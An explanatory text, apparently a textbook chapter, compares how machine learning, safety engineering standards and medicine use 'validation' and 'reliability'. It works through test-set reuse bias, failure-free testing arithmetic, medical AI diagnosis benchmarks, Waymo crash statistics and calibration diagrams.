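| 100 | 10,000 | 90.8% |

The scores of real candidates are rarely independent, because the candidates are tested on the same 1,000 images and similar networks tend to fail on the same difficult ones. If the correlation between any two scores is ρ, the expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the best of 100 scores is about 91.2% on average. Real candidates also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. The winning score is still too high on average, and nobody can tell by how much from the score alone.

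An untouched test set solves this problem. If the developers score the winner on 1,000 new images, the luck that helped it win does not carry over, because those images did not influence the choice. The expected score is 90%. Any one score can still be off by chance, but it is as likely to be too low as too high, and about 95% of such scores would fall between 88.1% and 91.9%.

The bias returns if the developers keep using the same test set. Suppose they are disappointed by the first result, change the network and test again, and after 20 rounds report the best result. If none of the changes made a real difference, that result would be about 91.8% on average under the same assumptions. This can happen even if no test image enters the training data, because the developers use the test results to decide what to change and which result to report. To judge whether a test result is independent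 evidence, an assessor should therefore ask how often the supplier used the test set and what the supplier changed afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that reuse does less harm in practice than this calculation allows. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for ImageNet, a set of photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for years. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, but those that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. That would be surprising if the old scores were a product of years of reuse. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, even though they had tried to copy the original collection method. If they are right, small differences in how people gather images can affect scores more than repeated testing does.

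Images in different sets also have to differ in content. Two frames that a car's camera records a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical. If the supplier assigns frames to the sets at random, the test set will be full of near-copies of training images, and a good score will show little about how the system performs on new streets. The supplier can avoid this by putting all the frames from a drive in the same set.

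### Fitness for the intended use

In safety engineering, validation means confirming with objective evidence that something fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use or application, as ISO 9000 defines it. The evidence can take the same forms as in verification, but engineers compare the product with what its users need where they will use it.

Suppose the car maker requires the detector to cause no more than one false braking in 10,000 kilometres, and the detector meets this limit. In a trial with ordinary drivers, many switch the system off after the first false braking. Testing the detector on more images would not have revealed this behaviour. The detector has passed verification of that requirement, but the car maker can't claim that the system serves its intended use, because it can't back up drivers who have switched it off.

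The safety standards for particular industries start from the same general idea but apply the word to different things.

In civil aviation, validation means determining that the requirements for a product are correct and complete. This definition comes from ARP4754, the engineering association SAE International's guidelines for developing aircraft and their systems. Engineers validate a requirement by tracing it to its source, by analysis, modelling or tests, by comparison with similar aircraft in service, and by expert review. They can do much of this before anything is built, so a supplier that reports it has "validated the braking requirements" may not have built the brakes yet.

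In learned components, training examples take the place of a full specification. To apply aviation's idea of validation fully, engineers would have to ask whether the training data are a correct and complete statement of what the component should do. This is difficult because it is much harder for a reviewer to notice that people in wheelchairs are missing from 50,000 photographs than from a list of 200 requirements.

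In ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, "safety validation" means using examinations and tests to gain assurance that the safety goals are adequate and that the vehicle achieves them. Safety goals are the top-level requirements that come out of the hazard analysis, such as "the car must not brake hard without cause". Engineers need a representative vehicle for safety validation because a goal can depend on whether the driver behind has time to react. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. A camera that works as designed but misses a pedestrian at dusk falls mainly under another standard, ISO 21448, which has its own validation activities.

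IEC 61508 puts more weight on where and when the check happens. Its overall safety validation comes after engineers have installed and commissioned the equipment. In a chemical plant, they might feed a high-pressure signal into the shutdown system, measure whether the real valve closes in time, and compare the result with the written safety requirements. If those requirements give the wrong pressure limit, the system can pass this test and still let the vessel burst. The standard relies on its earlier steps, especially the hazard analysis, to get the requirements right. Someone used to ISO 9000 might well describe much of this validation as verification of the finished system. It also resembles Boehm's formal definition of validation, in which engineers check finished software against the software requirements.

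An engineer who moves from aviation to process plant may see "validation complete" and think the requirements have been thoroughly reviewed, when the phrase refers to a test on site. An engineer moving the other way may think the equipment works, when the phrase refers to a review of the requirements. Safety engineering therefore has no single correct meaning of "validation" for machine learning to have departed from. But all the safety engineering usages concern evidence for a particular use, which a tuning score was never meant to provide.

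### Validation in medicine

Medical researchers generally validate a model by testing it without changing it. Walston and colleagues explain that researchers in this tradition mostly worked with hand-designed features. They had no separate tuning stage, so they didn't need a name for tuning data and could use "validation" to mean the final test.

Medical researchers distinguish internal from external validation. In internal validation, the test patients come from the same pool as the development data, for instance through random splitting or cross-validation. In external validation, the data come from outside that pool, usually from another hospital, another country or a later period. Evaluating a model on a machine-learning test set is therefore often internal validation in medical terms. The machine-learning "validation set" is used during development, so it corresponds to neither.

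External data can expose errors that an internal test cannot. John Zech and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 with networks trained to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They trained one network on images from two American hospital systems. About a third of the images from one system showed pneumonia, against about one in a hundred from the other. Networks could identify an image's source almost perfectly, and the source alone was a strong clue to the diagnosis. When tested on new images from the same two systems, the network gave a patient with pneumonia a higher score than a patient without it in about 93% of random pairs. On images from a third source, the figure was about 82%. The new images from the original two systems contained the same clue, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

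For the pedestrian detector, an external test could use images from a country where the supplier has never driven. This still wouldn't be validation in the ISO 9000 sense, because recorded images can't show whether the car stops in time or whether drivers leave the system on. An external test in medicine has similar limits if it only runs a model on another hospital's stored records.

The medical usage and Ripley's came into conflict when machine-learning researchers began to publish in medical journals. The best-known example is a 2016 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, whose title begins "Development and Validation". In it, Varun Gulshan and colleagues at Google described a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. They called the data for choosing settings the "tuning set" and the data for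 the final test the "validation set". According to Walston and colleagues, most of Gulshan's team were AI specialists who used the machine-learning terms in other journals. Researchers who later tried to reproduce the work used "validation set" and "test set" for the same two roles, and noted that they had changed the terms.

Other well-known articles from the same years show how little a reader could rely on the journal for guidance:

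| Article | Data for choosing settings | Data for the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues, 2016, retinal disease | Tuning set | Validation set |
| Replication of that work | Validation set | Test set |
| Chilamkurthy and colleagues, 2018, head scans | Part of the development data | Validation data |
| Milea and colleagues, 2020, swelling of the optic nerve | Validation set | Testing set |

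The "validation" results in Gulshan's article come from a final test, while those in its replication come from development. Comparing them directly would tend to favour the replication, as the selection calculation shows. Walston and colleagues argue that such naming could easily confuse researchers, but they do not document a case in which it led to a wrong medical decision. Some newer reporting guidelines avoid the word "validation".

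The usages would give the sentence "We validated the pedestrian detector" very different meanings:

| Usage | What the supplier did | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Compared candidate networks on the tuning images | The winner's score is probably too high |
| ARP4754 | Checked that the requirements are correct and complete | The detector may not meet them, or may not exist yet |
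| ISO 26262 | Tested a representative car and confirmed that its safety goals are adequate and achieved | The camera may miss pedestrians without any malfunction |
| IEC 61508 | Tested the installed system against its safety requirements | The requirements may overlook a hazard |
| Medicine, internal | Ran the finished network on unused images from the same towns | The network may rely on clues peculiar to those towns |
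| Medicine, external | Ran the finished network on images from elsewhere | The car may not stop in time, or drivers may switch the system off |

### Diagnosing simulated patients

A recent medical system shows how far good results on recorded cases can go towards validation for use. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), published on 22 October alongside an article in *Science*, describes MAI-DxO, a program that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors discussing a case. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians reached it in 36% of cases when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a separate set of more typical emergency cases, the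 system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the study and explains how a case runs. A physician or program first receives a summary of two or three sentences, with details such as the patient's age and main complaint. The physician or program can then ask a question, order a test or give a final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full published case and provides only the information requested. Another model, the Judge, scores the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale, where four or five counts as correct.

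Nori and colleagues use "validation" in several senses. They divide their cases into 248 for validation and 56 for testing, which is the machine-learning sense. They also say they validated the Gatekeeper, meaning that physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. To validate the Judge, they compared its verdicts with those of physicians, who disagreed with it on five of 112 diagnoses. Finally, they say that future work should validate the system in everyday clinics. They state explicitly that their results do not establish clinical efficacy, though a hurried reader could combine these uses of the word and conclude that the system has been clinically validated.

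As a machine-learning evaluation, the design was careful. The developers did not train the language model on the cases, but their choice of instructions and panel roles could still have fitted the 248 development cases too closely. To guard against this, they kept the 56 newest cases hidden and ran nothing on them until the methods were final. The headline scores of 2025 covered all 304 cases, and including the development cases could have inflated them. The system did about as well on the 56 hidden cases, however, so there is little sign of inflation. With so few hidden cases, the standard error at 80% accuracy is about five percentage points.

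The hidden cases also guarded against memorisation, since most appeared after the training cutoffs of the models then under test. This protection weakens as Microsoft adds newer models, because a model released in 2026 may have trained on text about cases from 2024 and 2025.

The comparison with physicians is harder to interpret. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025), in *AI vs doctors*, objected that the 2025 study had denied its 21 generalist physicians the textbooks and colleagues they would normally consult. Nori and colleagues had banned search engines because the published cases, with their answers, are online. The objection is partly answered by the 2026 results, in which references raised the physicians' score by 14 points but still left them far behind. However, such cases would normally go to specialists or to a team, and the comparison included neither.

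The study therefore supports the conclusion that, when the answers are truthful and the test results fit the case, the system chooses useful questions and reaches the published diagnosis much more often than a generalist working alone. That is a considerable achievement, on a task closer to a doctor's work than answering multiple-choice questions, but it does not yet show that the system would serve patients in a clinic.

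None of the difficult cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 patients in a clinic have a serious disease, and the system recognises 83% of them, or about eight. If it also wrongly reports a serious disease in 5% of the other 990, it produces about 50 false alarms, and only one alarm in seven is right. If it does so in 0.5%, it produces about five, and most alarms are right. The 83% score is consistent with either false alarm rate. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but a single accuracy figure for them does not separate false alarms from missed diseases.

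Misleading test results and patients who forget things or misunderstand questions are also probably less common in the benchmark than in a busy emergency department. When someone orders a test that the published case does not mention, the Gatekeeper, which has access to the final diagnosis, generates a plausible result that fits the rest of the case. This was a sensible choice, since answering "not available" would have hinted that the request was on the wrong track.

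It can also be hard to say which system the results apply to. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 alone, with a simple prompt, scored 78.9% on the difficult cases, and that MAI-DxO added only about four points. With the newer GPT-5.5, MAI-DxO raised the score from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, it made little difference with either model. A hospital that buys MAI-DxO with one model can't rely on results obtained with another, just as a car maker can't reuse test results after retraining its detector.

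Validation in the ISO 9000 sense would also require Microsoft to settle on an intended use. The system could advise a doctor who is puzzled by a rare disease, or question patients directly before they see a doctor. These uses have different users and hazards, and they need different evidence. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the researchers will next test the system's ability to triage patients in emergency waiting rooms. Triage, which means deciding who needs care first, doesn't require naming the disease, and a system that names rare diseases well may still be bad at it, so the 83% is weak evidence for that use.

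The triage study will take place at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients will receive their normal care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. Real patients, the most important thing missing so far, will replace the Gatekeeper.

The emergency cases add less geographic variety than one might expect. According to 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, they came from a database called MIMIC-IV-ED, whose records come from the same Boston hospital, Beth Israel. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes another study there, in which an OpenAI model matched or outperformed doctors on the records of actual emergency patients. Google's diagnostic system AMIE has also been tested in a clinical study at Beth Israel. A medical researcher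 would still want external validation in a hospital with different patients, equipment and record-keeping habits.

Because the doctors will treat everyone in the usual way, the planned comparison can show how often MAI-DxO agrees with them and perhaps who was right. To find out whether patients do better with the system, researchers would have to let its advice influence treatment and track the results.

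## Reliability in safety engineering: failure rates and how they are shown

In safety engineering, reliability is the probability that a system performs a required function without failure, for a stated time and under stated conditions. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) uses a definition that also includes a stated level of confidence. A supplier that calls its pedestrian detector "99.9% reliable" has given only the probability, and an assessor can't use that number without knowing the function, time, conditions and confidence level it applies to.

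A detector whose program never crashes can score 100% for processing camera frames while missing half the pedestrians. The assessor probably cares about a different function, such as triggering the brakes in time when the car is about to hit someone. Stating the operating time is just as important, because a system that gets through one hour of driving with probability 99.9% gets through 1,000 independent hours with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The conditions matter too, since a figure from dry summer days may not hold on a wet night. Confidence in the figure depends on the amount of evidence. One failure in 1,000 encounters and 100 failures in 100,000 both give 99.9%, but the result from the smaller sample could easily be due to luck.

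### Failure rates and failures on demand

The simplest model of reliability over time assumes a constant failure rate, λ. If we divide a period *t* into *n* short steps, the system fails in each step with probability λt/n, so it survives them all with probability (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the steps get shorter, this approaches

R(t) = exp(−λt).

Suppose a component fails on average once in 100,000 hours, so λ = 0.00001 per hour. Its reliability is 99.0% over 1,000 hours, 90.5% over 10,000 hours and 36.8% over 100,000 hours. Nearly two thirds of such components therefore fail before the mean time to failure of 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years.

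A constant failure rate also means that a component that has worked for five years is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. This is often a fair approximation for electronics after the period of early failures and before they start to wear out, but a bad one for brake pads, which wear down with use.

Some safety systems rarely have to act. A reactor shutdown system may wait for years, so its failures per hour are a poor guide to whether it will work when needed. Engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to perform its function. For emergency braking, each imminent collision with a pedestrian is a demand. For systems that act continuously, such as flight controls, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

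IEC 61508 sets the targets for its four safety integrity levels in these two measures. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, point out that "safety integrity" in the standard is the reliability of a safety function. For cars, ISO 26262 uses separate grades, A to D, which engineers assign by considering how often a hazardous situation arises, how well the driver can control it and how severe the harm could be.

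### How much failure-free testing a claim needs

Suppose a system fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the other demands. It gets through *n* demands without failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with confidence *C* that the true failure probability is below *p*, testers choose *n* so that a system with failure probability *p* would pass with a chance of no more than 1 − C. This gives

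n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure on demand is at most p = 0.001 takes 2,995 demands without a failure. For p = 0.0001, it takes 29,956. These numbers come from the formula ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p), rounded up, where C is the confidence level. Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, the number of demands is roughly 3/p for 95% confidence, or 4.6/p for 99%. The same formula gives the 135 traffic-sign images in the example from Jöckel and colleagues, with C = 0.999 and p = 0.05.

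For a continuous function, testers need 3/λ hours at 95% confidence. The table shows how much failure-free evidence supports the weaker end of each SIL band:

| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Failure-free demands | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 30 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 300 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 million (340 years) |
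| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 3,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 30,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A single failure during testing raises the number of demands needed to support p = 0.001 from 3,000 to about 4,700. If the developers repair the fault, they have a different system, and the repair may have introduced a new fault, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

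The arithmetic is easy, and Ladkin and Littlewood warn that this tempts companies to "put in the numbers" without checking whether the formula applies. They describe a client who wants to use an operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, more than the table requires. The logs don't justify the SIL 3 claim, because the formula applies only if future inputs follow the same probability distribution, called the operational profile, as past inputs. The client would have to show that the new use has the same profile, down to the order and relative timing of the inputs, and Ladkin and Littlewood can't see how anyone would do that for an operating system.

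The two profiles must be exactly the same, as another of their examples shows. Some critical software stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches it into maintenance mode. The logs from ordinary use contain no such combination. If the new application occasionally produces it, the software will fail there, even though the two profiles are otherwise identical.

The people running the test must also notice every failure, and the record must not depend on some circumstance that nobody wrote down. In one assessment, the developers were sure their software did not rely on GPS signals, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

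The supplier of the pedestrian detector would need about 3,000 separate encounters, because camera frames from the same encounter are nearly identical and don't count as separate demands. The encounters would need to have the mix of streets, weather and people that the car will meet in use, and someone would have to judge correctly whether the detector succeeded in each. That is a lot of work, but a car maker could do it. Testing becomes a problem when the failure rate to be shown is much lower.

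### One failure in a billion hours

Some equipment on civil aircraft must have a failure rate below one per billion hours. By the 3/λ rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their system is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A single copy on test would take 1.14 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

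Butler and Finelli then examined two possible shortcuts. One is to track how a program improves as developers remove bugs and extrapolate from the trend. In an experiment by other researchers, a program failed on 98% of inputs at first and on less than 0.1% by the sixth stage of debugging. Extending that trend, they calculated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because a rare bug takes a long time to appear.

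The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority result. Suppose each version is wrong once in a million runs, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two are wrong together in an hour is about one in 100 million. If their errors coincide, the chance could be as high as one in 100. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions fail independently, using 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, and found far more coincident errors than independence would produce. Programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. To show that coincident errors are rare enough, testers would need as many hours as they would to test the whole system directly.

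Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or give up measuring reliability by experiment at these levels, and they found neither option appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), reached much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them with the evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the probability that a system lasts another *t* hours after t₀ hours without failure is

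t₀ / (t₀ + t).

If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires having already observed a billion. Someone who tests for only 1,000 hours and claims a million failure-free hours is relying almost entirely on what they believed before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as a development method's good record, could justify such a strong belief. If we knew nothing about a method beforehand and it then succeeded in all of ten projects, the expected probability of success in the next one is 11/12. The one in twelve chance of failure is far higher than one in a billion. Proofs help more, but they can contain mistakes, and they apply to a formal description of the system, not to the real system. Combining several kinds of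 evidence supports stronger claims, but for some applications these are still several orders of magnitude short of what is needed.

Such reliable systems may still exist. Many copies in service can provide an operating record that no test could, but only after people have started to depend on them.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but these raised other doubts, such as whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program judging the results was correct. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain needed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per demand, while a newer reactor proposed for Britain needed 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini added that the lowest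 failure probability anyone can support depends on the system and the available evidence, so the limit for a protection system with a few lines of code differs from that for an air traffic control network. They rejected the common reading of their work that nobody can ever support a claim better than 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop asks whether the software needs such a low failure rate. If something else usually prevents an accident when the software fails, and developers correct each fault once it shows up in service, the expected number of accidents can stay small even if the software misses the target.

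### Does software have a failure rate?

A random failure comes from physical wear or chance, such as radiation flipping a bit in a memory chip, while a systematic failure comes from a flaw in design and recurs whenever the conditions that trigger it do. Engineers can count how often identical chips fail at random and install a spare, but a spare copy of a faulty program doesn't help because it makes the same mistake on the same input.

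Some assessors conclude that failure rates are unsuitable for software. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) argues that measuring software as if it failed randomly is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design flaws that cause its failures. Khlaaf describes the established approach as requiring developers to follow more rigorous practices at higher SILs, which practitioners call production excellence. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think demanding failure probabilities for software wastes resources and tempts people to delude themselves.

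Others accept that software failures are systematic but still treat them as random events when the software is in use. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that a program is either right or wrong on any given input, and running it again gives the same result. But the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the failures are unpredictable too. Even Butler and Finelli, who doubt that anyone can measure very low failure rates, describe software this way.

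The pedestrian detector might miss everyone in a wheelchair and nobody else. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a wheelchair user, its failure probability would be 0.001 per encounter, although nothing about the network is random. Outside a hospital, where the share might be one in 50, the same network would have a failure probability of 0.02. A software failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its operational profile.

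The example also supports Khlaaf's objection. From a test result of 0.001 alone, the developers could not tell that wheelchairs were the problem, and a low average could hide the fact that one group of people had no protection. Someone who looked for hazards and gaps in the data might find the flaw much sooner.

Relying on rigour alone leaves it unclear how reliable the software is. IEC 61508 sets a target failure probability for a safety function, but as Ladkin and Littlewood note, it doesn't require developers to show that the software meets its share of that target. It recommends development methods instead. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still did not agree on what following those methods shows about the reliability achieved. Anyone who says one set of practices is better than another presumably means that it leads to fewer accidents,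 which is a claim about frequency.

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) takes a middle position. Ashmore, who worked at a British defence laboratory, argues that reliability figures matter for showing that developers have reduced risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and that these figures can be obtained in at least one meaningful case but probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require them, so a team that only follows the standard may miss a chance to reduce risk.

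Khlaaf applies the objection to failure rates to AI, but also explains why following good development practice gives less confidence in AI than in ordinary software. The design of ordinary software determines its behaviour, while the design of a learned model determines how it learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf therefore wants developers to specify an operational design domain for AI systems, search for hazards within it, and extend formal methods to the origin of the data.

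If careful development is weaker evidence of reliability for a learned component than for ordinary code, the argument probably has to rely more on statistical tests, at least for modest targets such as 0.001 per encounter. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), for example, estimates failure probabilities for learned classifiers from an operational profile. But an average failure probability isn't enough. The National Academies committee judged that today's learned components are not yet good enough for safety-critical use, partly because training keeps the average error low by tolerating more mistakes on rare cases. The committee wants developers to verify accuracy across the whole range of operating conditions. For the detector, this would mean setting a separate requirement for wheelchair users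 and testing it separately.

### Reliable but unsafe, unreliable but safe

Reliability concerns whether a system does what its specification asks, and safety concerns whether people get hurt. The textbook chapter *Safety* illustrates the difference with Nancy Leveson's example of a tank that stores flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure may be higher and the explosion worse. A tank with thinner walls is less reliable, but a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets too high can make it safer.

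A system can also cause harm while every part works as specified. Suppose the specification requires the pedestrian detector to ignore anything shorter than 80 centimetres, to avoid braking for dogs and litter bins. The detector would then ignore a crawling toddler. Its reliability could still be perfect, because tests against the specification would not record a failure. Khlaaf's definition of safety includes harm from a system that meets its specification.

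A system can also be safe without being reliable. A delivery robot that stops and waits for help twenty times a day is unreliable, but it may rarely hurt anyone if it always stops in a safe place. Railway engineers have long designed signals to show red when they fail, which delays trains but prevents collisions. This approach only works if the system has a safe state to fail into. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its flight controls have to be reliable for it to be safe.

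Reliability and safety nearly coincide when the required function is itself a safety function. A reactor shutdown system that fails to act on demand is both unreliable and dangerous. Dong and colleagues use "reliability" and "safety" interchangeably when they discuss the probability of safety-relevant failures. That is reasonable if the engineers have found all the important hazards and turned them into requirements, because a low failure rate won't reveal a hazard they missed.

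### 270 million driverless miles

In 2016, the research organisation RAND asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives RAND's answer as 275 million miles without a failure, at 95% confidence. This follows from the 3/p rule, where p is the human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

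A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover RAND's distance, and no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time. Waymo now adds about 50 million miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it covers RAND's distance in less than a year and a half. By June 2026, its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver, and Waymo calculated that they had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

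RAND's requirement of 275 million miles is for deaths and assumes that there will be none. Waymo's 82% reduction, over 270 million miles, is for injury crashes, of which there were many, so it does not show that Waymo has almost passed RAND's test. Waymo reported a reduction of 841 crashes in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). If 841 is 82% of the expected number, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, and Waymo had about 185.

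That is good evidence about injury crashes. With 185 crashes, chance has little effect on the estimate. If the crashes were independent and the human benchmark exact, the true reduction would lie between roughly 79% and 85%. The benchmark is probably a larger source of doubt than chance, because it is itself an estimate of how often humans would have crashed on the same streets.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the human rate, about three deaths would be expected in 270 million miles, so even a record with none would only just support the claim that Waymo is no worse than human drivers. With one fatal crash, the same claim would require about 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method for such records, with up to ten fatal crashes. It also cites a RAND estimate that showing a 20% improvement on human drivers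 would take 5 billion miles, but criticizes RAND and others for using a statistical distribution that is inaccurate when crashes are few.

The reported figure also depends on what counts as a failure. Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The reduction also depends on location. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as an exception to the 68% average.

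Developers of driverless cars also keep changing their software, so the miles don't all come from the same system. Applied strictly, the failure-free formula would restart the count with each new version, which seems too harsh for a small change to a car with a long record. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, a researcher who had reworked RAND's problem with colleagues suggests asking how much the driving adds to the confidence that developers already had. A calculation that starts from complete ignorance is unrealistic, because developers take many precautions before putting a car on the road. The researcher adds that people still claim great safety on far too little evidence.

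In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Several had entered an area closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything, and it paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide.

The injury figures and the regulator's finding are compatible. A car that drives into a closed construction area without hitting anyone creates a hazard but doesn't add to the count of injury crashes. Freeway closures also make up a tiny part of all driving. If they accounted for one mile in 10,000, Waymo's 270 million miles would include 27,000 miles of them. Driving those 27,000 miles without a failure would show only, at 95% confidence, that the cars fail less than once in 9,000 miles of freeway closures.

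Waymo could exclude such closures from the operational design domain, but the car would then have to recognise them. The National Academies committee warns that if a learned component determines whether a car is inside its domain, that component will make mistakes too. For example, a stretch of freeway that is inside the domain in the afternoon can fall outside it at night because a road crew has put out cones. The reliability figure for normal conditions then applies only if the car detects the cones.

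## Reliability in machine learning: accuracy, consistency and calibration

In machine learning, a "reliable" model may be one that makes few errors on a test set, keeps its accuracy when conditions change, gives confidence estimates that match how often it is right, gives the same answer every time, or succeeds on all of several attempts. A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. Machine-learning researchers seldom use "reliability" to mean the probability of operating without failure for a stated time or number of demands.

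### Test error and changed conditions

In its simplest usage, reliability refers to test error, the share of test examples that the model gets wrong. If the pedestrian detector misses the pedestrian in 50 of 10,000 test frames, its error is 0.5%, and a supplier might call it 99.5% reliable.

Other researchers call a model reliable if its performance holds up when the data shift, for instance from dry weather to rain. They can measure this with a ratio:

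robustness = accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions

If the detector finds 99.5% of pedestrians in dry weather and 92% in rain, the ratio is about 0.92. The ratio measures only stability, so a detector that finds 60% of pedestrians in both conditions scores a perfect 1, even though it misses too many to be used in a car.

### Calibration and the reliability diagram

Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Researchers check it with a graph called a reliability diagram. They sort the model's answers into groups by stated confidence and plot a point for each group, with the average confidence on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis. For a well-calibrated model, the points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model is overconfident. The term "reliability" comes from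 weather forecasting, where a forecaster is "reliable" if, for example, it rains on about 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain.

Suppose the detector draws 1,000 boxes, and people check whether each contains a pedestrian:

| Average confidence | Boxes | Share that contain a pedestrian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 55% | 5 points |
| 70% | 200 | 62% | 8 points |
| 80% | 300 | 70% | 10 points |
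| 95% | 400 | 88% | 7 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each group:

0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.4 × 7 = 7.9 percentage points.

All four points lie below the diagonal, so the detector is overconfident. Someone who relies on its scores to set the threshold for emergency braking would expect one false box in 20 at a score of 0.95, but the true figure is nearly one in eight.

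Calibration alone doesn't make the scores useful. About 74% of the boxes contain a pedestrian, so a detector that gave every box a score of 0.74 would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate the boxes that contain a pedestrian from those that don't. Researchers call the ability to separate them discrimination.

The diagram also leaves out missed detections, the failure that a safety assessor fears most. The detector gives confidence scores only to the boxes it draws, so it could miss half the pedestrians and still be perfectly calibrated.

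### The same task several times

Language models often answer the same question differently on different occasions. Developers can turn off the deliberate randomness, but some variation remains, partly because rounding in the calculation can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. Researchers therefore run each task several times. If a model succeeds on a task with probability *p*, one measure of its consistency on that task is

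(2p − 1)².

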